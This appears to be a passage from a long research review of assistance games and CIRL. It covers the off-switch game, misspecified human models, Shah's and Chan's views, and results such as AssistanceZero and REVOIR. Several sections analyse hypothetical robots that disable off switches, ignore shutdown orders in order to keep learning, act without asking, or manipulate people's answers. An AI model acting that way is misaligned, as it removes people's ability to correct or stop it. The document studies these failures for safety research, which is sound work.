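They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The robot sees the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p. A woman who always walks home on the shady side of the street may like shade and choose well, hate shade and always choose the worst option, or not care and walk there out of habit. All three explanations predict the same walk, so watching her on more streets won't show which is right.

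Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. The explanation in which she wants the opposite and always chooses badly is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about equally simple. The explanation from habit is simpler than any realistic account of her tastes and weaknesses. Part of the argument is informal, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a robot in this position does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

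They conclude that designers have to supply assumptions about how people go wrong, and that no amount of observation can replace them. An assistance game includes such assumptions in its human model, so a weak prior over goals isn't enough for Russell's argument. An error in a fixed human model can lead the robot to the wrong goal, and if the designers leave the model open as well, the evidence may never single out the right goal.

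*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more radical possibility that people have no true utility function for the robot to find, because some human values can't be weighed against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held. Every prior over utility functions would then leave out the truth. Alexander made a similar point when he wrote that someone who watched him write his blog post might infer that he had a preference for writing and deleting articles while frowning at the keyboard.

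### How far an error in the human model spreads

Even a good human model will be slightly wrong, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. The most hopeful evidence comes from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. For any human model and any set of observed actions from a continuous range, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but the robot is badly wrong about this person's goal, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person has a quirk at exactly the actions the robot observes, which they consider unlikely in practice.

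They then prove that the error stays in proportion if people's choices respond smoothly to their goals. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Under this condition, called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence between how people really behave and how the model says they behave, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

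Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to account poorly for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers brought the human model closer to the players' actual behaviour, the robot's estimate of the goal steadily improved. The goal in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the true value was among those the robot could consider. The tests are therefore evidence about cases where the human model is slightly wrong but the list of possible goals includes the right one.

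Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard human models before a robot draws faulty conclusions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders, for instance if one gives a reward of 0.001 where the other gives −0.001. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only if both functions rank all courses of action the same way.

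By this measure, they prove that the standard human models can't guarantee a roughly correct goal if the assumed discount factor γ, the weight on later rewards, is even slightly wrong. Let Φ assign any number to each state. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, the person's behaviour doesn't change, because the additions cancel out over time. The robot can't tell whether the additions are there, and normally it doesn't matter.

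If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.98, it treats an addition of 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward as harmless. But at the true discount factor, 0.01Φ(s′) of that addition doesn't cancel. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the robot may have inferred an extra reward of 10 for every visit to that state. The error has no upper limit, because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate found the same problem when the robot is slightly wrong about how people's actions affect the world or observes their behaviour slightly inaccurately. But a robot that assumes people are noisily rational can be completely wrong about how noisy they are and still infer the right ranking. Milli and colleagues had found much the same for a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the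 assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

These results show that nobody can guarantee a robot will avoid the unwanted addition. It still might, because many reward functions fit the behaviour in the example and the robot could pick one without the addition, perhaps because it is simpler. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers could avoid some of these problems by restricting the reward functions the robot considers, but they would have to make sure the true one was still included, which is the same condition Russell's prior has to meet.

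Both pairs of results can be true, since one pair concerns the errors people naturally make and the other concerns the worst case. The natural errors matter most for a household robot that its owner can always correct, but the worst case matters more for a robot that will eventually stop accepting corrections, because nobody can then undo a rare, large mistake.

### What an error of 0.1 per cent costs

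Russell made a separate argument about the case where the prior excludes the true goal but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different. By "0.1 per cent different", Russell meant that if the robot maximizes the nearby goal, people still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they would get from the true one. That is probably far better than they could do by themselves. In the marsh example, they would get about 99 instead of 50.

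This argument is sound, but it depends mostly on how Russell defines the difference between the goals. He measures it by the result, so a goal that is 0.1 per cent off can't lead to disaster. Designers can't measure it that way in advance. They may know that their list of features covers nearly everything, or that the robot predicts people's choices 99.9 per cent of the time, but they can't infer from either what will happen when the robot pursues the goal as hard as it can.

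*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an example that shows how much the type of error matters. A website's recommendation system affects four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. We also assume that none of the amounts can fall below zero.

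| What the system maximizes | Amounts of the four things | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| All four, with the right weights | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| All four, with each weight 10 per cent too high or too low | 5.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5 | 19.9 |
| Three of the four | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| Two of the four | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |

Getting every weight wrong by 10 per cent loses only half a per cent of the value, but leaving out one of the four things loses 13 per cent, because the system takes everything it can from whatever its goal omits.

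The losses in the table are limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor, losses can be unlimited. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. If something missing from the goal can then fall low enough, a system that keeps optimizing will eventually make people worse off than any given level. This holds whatever the designers left out and however the system optimizes. Hadfield-Menell thus helped supply a strong argument for taking omissions seriously.

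A goal that leaves nothing out can also fail because of a small error in one reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a robot that slightly confuses what people want with what they do to get it. The example has three states, which we can call winter, digging and harvest. Winter gives no reward and lasts 100 days on average. A day of digging gives a reward of −1. The robot can then keep digging or move on to the harvest, which gives a reward of 1,000 and is followed by winter. The best plan is to dig once and then harvest, which gives an average reward of about 9.8 a day over the whole cycle.

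Suppose the robot thinks its owner enjoys digging and values a day of it at 10, a hundredth of the value of the harvest. The robot now expects 10 a day from digging forever and only 9.9 a day from the full cycle. So it digs forever, and its owner gets −1 a day, the worst possible result.

A robot could easily get this idea from watching someone choose to dig. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards makes this mistake even with unlimited data, if people choose between short sequences of events partly by what they expect to happen afterwards. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within the sequence. A robot with a correct model of humans would avoid the error. The proof covers only this small example, but the researchers expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to reach often and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

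Some errors stay harmless even when the robot optimizes hard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers a score that adds an unrelated error to an option's true value. If very large errors are rare enough, choosing options with ever higher scores leads to ever higher true value. The danger comes from heavy-tailed errors, where huge overestimates are common enough to dominate the top scores.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose a remedy for an incomplete goal. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and give the robot a new goal that covers the things they currently care about most. This keeps making people better off as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the robot must also not hinder people's ability to adjust the goal. The remedy therefore only works if the robot already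 accepts correction, so it can't be a reason to expect that the robot will.

### The case for expecting a good enough prior

Alexander's paperclip robot would have to miss an enormous amount of evidence that people want to live. They look both ways before crossing the road, pay for hospitals and punish murder. Christiano, writing about realistic uncertainty, pointed out that a model of humans can be wrong about many details of how people decide and still imply that they don't want to die, which supports Russell. A robot that considers the possibility that people want to live, and doesn't take their behaviour as evidence of the opposite, will learn very early that they do.

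Only a different kind of mistake would produce the robot in the sketch. Its prior might leave out the wish to live, or the rule for choosing its goal might ignore that wish even though the robot knows about it. Russell expects designers to avoid such gross errors, while Yudkowsky expects them in any rule that designers can write today. The evidence that people want to survive also doesn't settle less obvious questions, such as what they would give up for a longer life or what they would want for their descendants, so a robot could keep everyone alive and still neglect much of what they value.

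According to Christiano, Russell hopes that cognitive science will keep pace with AI on these harder questions. The experiments by Hong and colleagues support this, since better human models led to better estimates of the goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot lost far more accuracy by wrongly assuming that people are noisily rational than it ever lost to the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person goes for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that doesn't know the person is short-sighted concludes that they care less about the distant reward than they do.

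But a human model that predicts people better doesn't always help the robot understand what they want. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared two assumptions a robot can make about someone who demonstrates a task. A literal person just does the task well, while a pedagogic person also tries to show the robot what the goal is. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fisac, the robot failed because it took a pedagogic person literally. Milli and Dragan prove that treating a literal person as pedagogic is at least as bad in any game where both players share a payoff, as long as the robot responds optimally to the person it assumes and pedagogic demonstrations are an improvement on literal ones.

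Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from an experiment with 60 people, some of whom had a financial reason to teach. The literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, although the pedagogic model predicted those people's behaviour better. They give a small example of how this can happen. One model of human behaviour makes nine observations four times as probable as another model does, but it gives the correct goals a joint probability of 12.5 per cent, against 14.8 per cent for the other. A robot needs to know how behaviour differs between people with different goals, and a model can predict behaviour well overall while getting those differences wrong.

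A prior that is good enough for one generation of AI may not be good enough for a more capable one, so cognitive science would also have to keep improving it. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an incomplete goal can make people better off at first and ruin them later, as the system goes on optimizing. Designers would need to notice that the prior was no longer good enough before the robot stopped accepting corrections, and the existing guarantees give them no way to detect this. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their result when its condition doesn't hold could get a catastrophically wrong goal without knowing it.

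## The reply that assistance games state a goal and are not a design

Russell's defence requires designers to supply a sound prior. Rohin Shah, a former CHAI student who has published on assistance games, defends them without assuming that anyone can supply one. Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He compares them to coherent extrapolated volition, the informal idea that Yudkowsky mentioned in the discussion of priors, which Shah calls English poetry about the same thing. Both describe a machine that people would be glad to have, but not how to build it.

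### An ideal assistant that refuses to shut down

Shah accepts the critics' main point, that an assistant might not let people switch it off, but thinks this is fine. He argues that if a toddler in a tantrum wished its parents were dead, parents who cared only about the toddler wouldn't kill themselves, because that would obviously be bad for the toddler. The robot in charge of the marsh is in the same position if it has really learned what the residents want.

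He gives a similar answer to the complaint that such a robot ends up like one with a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because a goal has to contain so much information that they expect to write down the wrong one. A robot that learns the goal can take its time. Suppose a superintelligent robot will look after people for a billion years, and every year is equally valuable. A thousand years of study uses up a millionth of that time. The study is worthwhile if it has more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows, even if it settles only one yes-or-no question about what people want.

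Yudkowsky had argued that a robot stops learning when gathering more evidence would do more harm than good by its own goals. Shah's arithmetic is compatible with that rule, but it suggests that a robot with so much at stake would take a very long time to stop. That long period of learning doesn't give people an off switch, because the robot has to stay on to study.

All of this assumes that the designers got the set of possible goals and the human model exactly right. Shah says that they obviously don't know how to do this, and that assistance games therefore don't solve the alignment problem. Russell expects designers to write a prior broad enough to keep the robot cautious and willing to ask permission. Shah's defence doesn't depend on that forecast, because he claims only that a correctly specified assistant would be worth having, with or without a working off switch.

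Another participant replied that the missing switch becomes much more worrying once somebody tries to build the assistant, because it leaves less room for error. Shah agreed, and had already listed narrow safety margins as a drawback. He was less sure that a slightly wrong model of humans would lead to disaster, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

The same participant thought the danger was greatest for a robot that learns only from what people do. Someone who longs for a better world is unlikely to spend the day writing a short computer program that would bring it about. A robot that expects people to act in the way that best serves their goals, apart from random mistakes, could conclude that they don't much want a better world. Shah answered that any realistic system would also learn from what people say, and they can tell it that some futures would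 be terrible. The robot couldn't believe everything they said, but he thought enough work on its model of humans might lead to acceptable results.

### Who writes the prior in a trained network

Shah doesn't work on assistance games himself, mainly because of how developers now build capable AI. In the examples so far, designers write down the candidate goals, a prior and a human model, but a developer who trains a neural network writes none of these. Training searches a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well on the training examples, and that program is the capable reasoner. For the developer to get the safety of an assistance game, the program itself would have to keep track of what people might want and narrow the possibilities by observing them.

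The developer can't write this into the program, because training constrains only what the program does on the training examples, and many different programs do equally well on those. Suppose a developer trains the attic robot on thousands of attics and rewards it for asking before it throws out letters that the owner might treasure. One program that gets the full reward estimates how the owner feels about each object and asks when it is unsure. Another asks whenever it finds handwriting. The two behave identically until they find a box of old medals, which the second program throws out. Shah adds that trying to ensure that training produces the first kind of program leads to many of the problems that other alignment researchers already work on.

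This reason depends on a forecast about how highly capable AI will be built. Shah would be excited about assistance games if he thought such AI would probably come from explicit planning or search, where designers can set the assumptions themselves. Russell had raised that possibility in the exchange with Yudkowsky, using AlphaZero as an example.

In a later discussion, Shah separated the problem of saying what an AI system should do from the problem of getting it to do that. Assistance games address the first problem and deep learning addresses the second, so developers can use deep learning to train a system to play an assistance game, as Shah and several CHAI colleagues have done. He spends most of his time on the second problem, which he considers more pressing. He also noted that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are very much like assistants, which he counted as a successful prediction,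 but he doubted that the work on CIRL had done much to bring this about. In the same discussion, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, said with moderate confidence that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning.

### Chan, the survey and Christiano

Lawrence Chan was a PhD student at CHAI, with Russell as one of his advisers, when Scott Alexander published the exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022. In response, Chan borrowed Shah's metaphor and said that CIRL was not an algorithm anyone should try to implement explicitly. He saw the off-switch game as an explanation of why people want corrigibility at all, which is that they want a machine to shut down when told to because they suspect it won't do what they want.

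Chan nevertheless placed himself much closer to Yudkowsky than to Russell. He expected that a robot with almost any prior and updating rule that people can write down would quickly stop deferring. He argued that designers are likely to make a mistake in one or the other, which is exactly when people need the robot to listen. He preferred methods that still work when the designers have got the AI "a fair bit wrong", which is close to what Carey had asked for in 2017.

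Chan didn't think this view was unusual at CHAI. In an informal survey by another student there, two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. Chan didn't say how many people answered or how the question was worded, so the survey is weak evidence about the strength of the arguments, but it is a reason not to treat CHAI as one side of the debate. Chan estimated that fewer than half the people at CHAI focused on the safety of highly capable AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on CIRL, which is less than one in eight of the group. Chan also thought that Russell's beliefs were more nuanced than the published exchange suggested, and that Russell had thought a great deal about how to keep an AI corrigible throughout its life.

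In his reply to Vendrov, Christiano suggested that the critics might do better to object that CIRL restates the problem than to appeal to fully updated deference. A restatement can still be useful, for instance to explain the problem to AI researchers without talking about killer robots, but people should compare it with other statements of the problem, not with attempts to solve it. Christiano wasn't sure that Yudkowsky held this view, and he guessed that the critics didn't understand well what Hadfield-Menell thinks CIRL is.

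If CIRL is only a statement of the goal, a robot with a bad prior is not a counterexample, because CIRL doesn't include a method for finding a good prior. But then CIRL is also no reason to expect that a real machine will let its builders switch it off.

### What the proponents had promised

Critics could fairly treat assistance games as a design if the proponents presented them as one. Since 2016, the proponents have defined the problem, suggested research and given advice on how to build AI systems.

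The CIRL paper of June 2016 is mainly a definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their contribution as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", and warn that a real robot would face difficulties that the definition leaves out. They also derive an approximate algorithm, but it calculates how a person should teach, assuming the robot learns by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, a person who simply does the task well leads the robot to the best spot on a map, and the robot learns little else. The algorithm produces a route through both good spots, which gives the robot a better estimate of the rewards.

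In the June 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. In his view, they show what to aim for and what is likely to go wrong, but not how to build a system. He said that building current AI systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because existing Bayesian inference methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need to track. He concluded that researchers should invest heavily in methods for estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value.

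Hadfield-Menell also said he used the tool by fixing a strategy for the person and another for the robot, then working out how well the pair does under given assumptions. A researcher can then ask when a robot should have a strict off switch, a soft one that it can overrule, or none. He told Filan that it is probably a mistake to create systems whose behaviour approaches a fully rational policy in the limit. The fully updated robot is such a system, so he and Yudkowsky have a similar worry about it.

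Russell was more ambitious in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, quotes him as placing the off switch at "the core of the problem of control" for intelligent machines. Russell reasons that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too. He illustrates the off-switch game with an assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner. Like the attic robot, it does better by asking first. According to Neth, Russell considers the general result an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

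Work towards that aim is still research, but the proponents also gave design advice. "The Off-Switch Game" had already concluded that designers would make machines safer by leaving them suitably unsure of their goals. In summer 2021, around the time of the interview, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argued in the thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that people can approach the alignment problem "in theory and practice" by developing systems that respond to uncertainty about the goal. In one example, the owner of a coffee-making robot has written down a score for different drinks. If the robot took the score literally, it would buy cheap beans from black-market growers who damage the environment. Hadfield-Menell advises designing the robot to treat the score as evidence of what the owner wants, as in inverse reward design. The robot would then be very unsure about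 illegal purchases, because the owner never tested it on them.

In the interview, he had also spoken of using assistance games as a "design template", and expected near-term systems built on them to be easier to control. Others have continued to read the work this way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes CIRL as making a robot's well-founded uncertainty and correct model of people "a design principle rather than an accident".

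"Math poetry" is therefore a fair description of the 2016 definition and of how Shah and Chan use it, but not of everything Russell and Hadfield-Menell recommended. Although they never claimed to have a finished design for a machine that accepts shutdown, they did advise people to build machines that are unsure of their goals, and gave the off switch as one of the main reasons. So the critics had good reason to ask what would happen if somebody followed that advice and made a mistake.

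### A request for an implementation

An early online exchange shows how hard it is to criticize a design that exists only as a definition. One critic argued that a CIRL robot would manipulate people into having goals that are easy to satisfy. Another researcher asked whether the critic had ever seen an implementation that would do this, and thought that any such implementation would have to be contrived.

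The critic's example was a robot that can deliver to someone's home or to their office, where the office takes more energy. Suppose a correct delivery earns 10 points, the extra energy subtracts 1, and the two addresses are equally likely to be right. A robot that asks and then does as the person says averages 9.5 points. If the program defines the right address as whatever the person answers, the robot can get 10 by forcing them to answer "home". But the definition of CIRL fixes the person's goal before the robot's first move. Forcing the answer doesn't change where the person wants the delivery, so going to their home is right only half the time. That averages 5 points, less than the robot gets by asking, so it has no reason to force the answer.

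The other researcher argued that an error in the robot's model of people wouldn't bring back the manipulation. A robot that believes people's answers always match their goals must believe that it can't influence the answers, so it has no reason to try. The critic replied that such a robot could still behave badly. If someone is forced at gunpoint to say they are as happy as can be, a robot that assumes people are perfectly rational will conclude that they like being threatened. The critic had not yet seen a decent Bayesian proposal for learning values. The other researcher agreed that specifying how people's behaviour depends on what they want is very difficult, and said this would be a more direct criticism.

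The second researcher asked for an implementation, which turned an argument about manipulation into one about misspecification. The definition rules out the delivery robot's trick by fixing the goal in advance. But whoever builds the robot still has to supply the model of the human, and the critics expect the mistakes to be in that model.

### What researchers have built

Hadfield-Menell's early systems were small. One, which he described to Filan, used inverse reward design in a simulated robot that crosses a park to reach pots of gold and prefers dirt paths to grass. The designer had only parks without lava in mind, so the reward function is not a reliable guide to the value of lava. The robot can infer this and consider a wide range of possible values for lava, but if it maximizes the average reward over that range, it may still go straight through the lava.

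Hadfield-Menell therefore made the robot plan for bad cases, and the first attempt failed completely. The robot's model of the human predicts the same behavior for a reward function and for that function with 100 points added everywhere. The reward functions that the robot inferred therefore differed by arbitrary amounts, which often mattered more than the real differences between them. He fixed this by choosing a reference point that was assigned the same value under every function, and this choice determined what the robot did when it was very unsure. The designer still had to decide what the robot should fall back on, because its uncertainty didn't determine how it should be cautious.

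In April 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, published a much larger system, AssistanceZero. A player builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten kinds of block, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The player and the assistant both gain a point for every correct change to the building and lose a point for every wrong one.

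The CIRL paper had shown how to turn an assistance game into a decision problem for a single agent, but the number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states multiplied by the number of goals. With 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, no computer could list the hidden states, let alone update a probability for each. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that works by trial and error. From the same noisy score, it had to learn both to guess the plan and to act on the guess. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version built 7 per cent of the house.

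In that version, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward had removed that incentive.

AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. Its neural network has four outputs:

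- the action the assistant should take
- how much reward to expect from here on
- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house
- what the player is likely to do next

A search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant chooses one. So the designers did decide where the system would represent its uncertainty about the goal, the step Shah said was missing from ordinary deep learning. But once trained, the assistant did just as well when the researchers skipped the search and used only the first output. The explicit probabilities helped train the assistant, but after training it no longer needed to plan with them. Any uncertainty that affects its choices at that point is somewhere in the trained network, as in Shah's objection.

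The researchers also needed a human model to train the assistant with. Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions. After five minutes they had built 42 per cent of a house on average. Two simulated players trained to score as well as possible had built 96 and 97 per cent by then, and their moves were poor predictions of what people did. A player trained purely to imitate the recordings had built only 17 per cent. A combination of imitation and planning reached 44 per cent, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to compare different kinds of assistant:

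| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Building actions by the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict what players do | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the remaining extra blocks after the player broke one.

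This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but it doesn't test shutdown. The assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. To reproduce the off-switch game in Minecraft, the researchers would have to add a switch that lets the player turn the assistant off and an action that lets the assistant disable the switch.

The task also avoids the error that worries the critics most. The system can represent any arrangement of blocks, so the true goal is always among those it can consider. During training, the computer has the plan and can score every block correctly. Nobody has a comparable collection of correct human goals to train on, so choosing the training goals for a system meant to learn what people value in general would raise the problem of the prior again.

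Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train chatbots in the same way. The messages would be the moves, and the goals would be written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more questions and to have less incentive to deceive the user, since the judge would be given the real task. The result would depend on how good the judge was and on which tasks the developers thought to include.

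### Successors in 2026

By September 2026 another group had applied an assistance game to language models without training them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that decides whether to ask the user a question. A language model writes a few guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's possible answers and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks the question if the improvement is worth more than the trouble of reading and answering it, much as the attic robot does.

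In one test, REVOIR planned household tasks, such as making an omelette, for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked the user less when the user could correct its answer afterwards.

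Ordinary language models didn't pick up this behaviour just by reasoning for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that increasing the models' reasoning effort made them ask for fewer clarifications, apparently because they spent the extra effort on writing a better answer.

In 2022 Chan doubted that anyone would find a good way to get explicit probabilities for the tasks that the best AI systems perform. The one exception he mentioned, which he called "trollish", was asking a language model how sure it is. REVOIR does something close to this, and it works well enough to be useful. Its designers wrote the rule that turns uncertainty into questions, so people can inspect it. But the guesses and their scores still come from a trained network, and if the user's real wish isn't among the guesses, the rule can't correct for that. In some of the tests the user can end the conversation, but the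 system can't prevent this, so the tests don't show whether it would resist shutdown.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's influence over what happens next, without trying to infer the user's goals. Programmers in their user study preferred it to a baseline assistant. Dragan, a co-author of the CIRL paper, also worked on the project. Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists it alongside AssistanceZero. According to the overview, the field aims to understand what can go wrong when people are directly involved in training a model, and then to build tools that make it easier for the model to learn what they want.

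Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved in July 2026 that a person and an assistant who play repeatedly can learn to cooperate with a practical amount of computation. Over many rounds, they get at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have earned, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero. The researchers also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Developers will therefore have to settle for an approximation of the ideal assistant in general, even when the two players share a goal.

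Only Lazarski and Fisac, also writing in July 2026, call their robot corrigible, and they mean that the person can steer it to any of the goals it considers, whatever it believed at the start. The robot treats each of the person's moves as a hint about the goal. In the block-building game, placing a block on top would clearly signal one shape, so when the person places it at the side, the robot infers that they want the other. In the class of games they study, one such move makes the robot certain of the goal, so it is easy to direct but also fully updated after a single turn. By the corollary in "The Off-Switch Game", such a robot would gain nothing from leaving an off switch alone, and would have a reason to disable it if it expected the person to make a mistake.

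## Later results on which assumptions deference needs

The first theorem of "The Off-Switch Game" covers the case where the robot faces a single decision, the human is rational, and asking the human has no downside. Since 2017, several researchers have changed assumptions like these to see whether the robot still defers to the human. Some of the failures they found can occur even when the robot's prior is correct and it is still learning, so the critics' two main objections don't cover them.

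### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis of a human who makes mistakes assumed that the robot's belief was normally distributed and, in their main example, that the human was noisily rational. Wängberg and colleagues removed both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*.

They also made the human a full player. The human has only two possible answers, so every mistake means choosing the worse one. Someone who makes mistakes therefore behaves like a perfectly rational person who usually tries to maximize U but sometimes tries to maximize −U. In their version, chance decides which of these goals the human has, and the robot doesn't find out. The two players want the same thing if the human's goal is to maximize U, but whatever one gains the other loses if it is to maximize −U.

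The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its average benefit if it is good, and L its average harm if it is bad. The human blocks a good action with probability b₊ and a bad one with probability b₋. Acting is better than waiting if and only if

p × b₊ × G > (1 − p) × b₋ × L

The left side is the good that the human would prevent, and the right side is the harm. (The condition as printed could never be true, but the expected values in their proof lead to this one.)

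Suppose the owner of the attic hates parting with things, and keeps clutter half the time and treasured letters 95 per cent of the time. The left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.95 × 20 = 3.8, so the robot throws the letters out without asking, even though the owner hardly ever makes the more serious mistake. The noisily rational model can't describe this owner, because in that model someone erratic enough to keep half the clutter would also throw out half the treasured letters.

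The result, which came out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, extends the Berkeley analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. It doesn't answer the critics, because all five numbers are the robot's own estimates, and a robot with the wrong prior would get them wrong even though the formula is right.

### Many rounds, human error and the cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave kept the robot's prior the same but changed the number of rounds, the human's reliability and the penalty for asking a question. In their version, the human can tell the robot to switch off but can't force it to.

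Their first example lasts 100 rounds and has two actions. Action a is worth −1 each time and action b is worth 1. In the first round the robot proposes a, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that a isn't worth doing. In a one-round game it would have no reason to stay on, but here it has 99 rounds left and hasn't yet asked about b.

Suppose the robot thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. It can ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose b in the next one. If the human approves, the robot can do b in all 99 remaining rounds. Staying on is worth 49.5 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot stays on.

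This is a small version of Yudkowsky's robot, which avoids shutdown in order to learn. But the human in the example would welcome the disobedience, which gains them 99 points. They said "off" only because they had no other way to refuse a.

Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third answer, "wait", which means the robot should drop the proposal but stay on. With this option, a rational human who might want b says "wait". If the human says "off" instead, the robot can infer that nothing it could propose is worth doing, so it has no reason to disobey.

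The repair works only if the robot trusts the human to choose the right word. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time the human says "off" when another answer would have been right, though they never approve anything harmful. After hearing "off", the robot lowers its probability that b is good from 50 to about 9 per cent. Asking about b in the next round is still worth

1/11 × 0.9 × 99 = 8.1

so the robot ignores the order. If questions are free and the human never approves a bad action, any error rate above zero is enough to make the robot ask again.

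Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes in longer games, because they have to judge whole plans that branch according to what they say later. People could reduce these mistakes by approving only plans in which the robot checks back before every small step. A commenter doubted that small steps are safe to judge, since someone approving single bits sent over an internet connection has little idea what the finished message will do. The designer also has to choose the size of a step. The CIRL paper treats making paperclips as one action, but a designer could equally treat running the factory or bending a piece of wire as one action.

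Designers could instead make the robot believe, wrongly, that people never make mistakes. It would then obey every order to shut down, but it would also trust every approval. If someone approved a plan without noticing that it would do damage, the robot would conclude that they wanted the damage and might cause more.

Checking back before every step also takes up the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would be harmless but practically useless. If each question reduces the value to the attic's owner by 0.5, a robot that is 95 per cent sure the letters are clutter still asks, because a perfect answer is worth 1 to it. At 99 per cent the answer is worth only 0.2, and the robot goes ahead. The original game counts going ahead without asking as disabling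 the switch, but here the robot would still stop if the owner told it to.

Freedman and Gleave thought such failures were often mild. The disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause, look for more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just refused. Freedman and Gleave suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and finding out how much is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Gleave doubted that strict corrigibility is desirable, and preferred a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, as long as its uncertainty is accurate.

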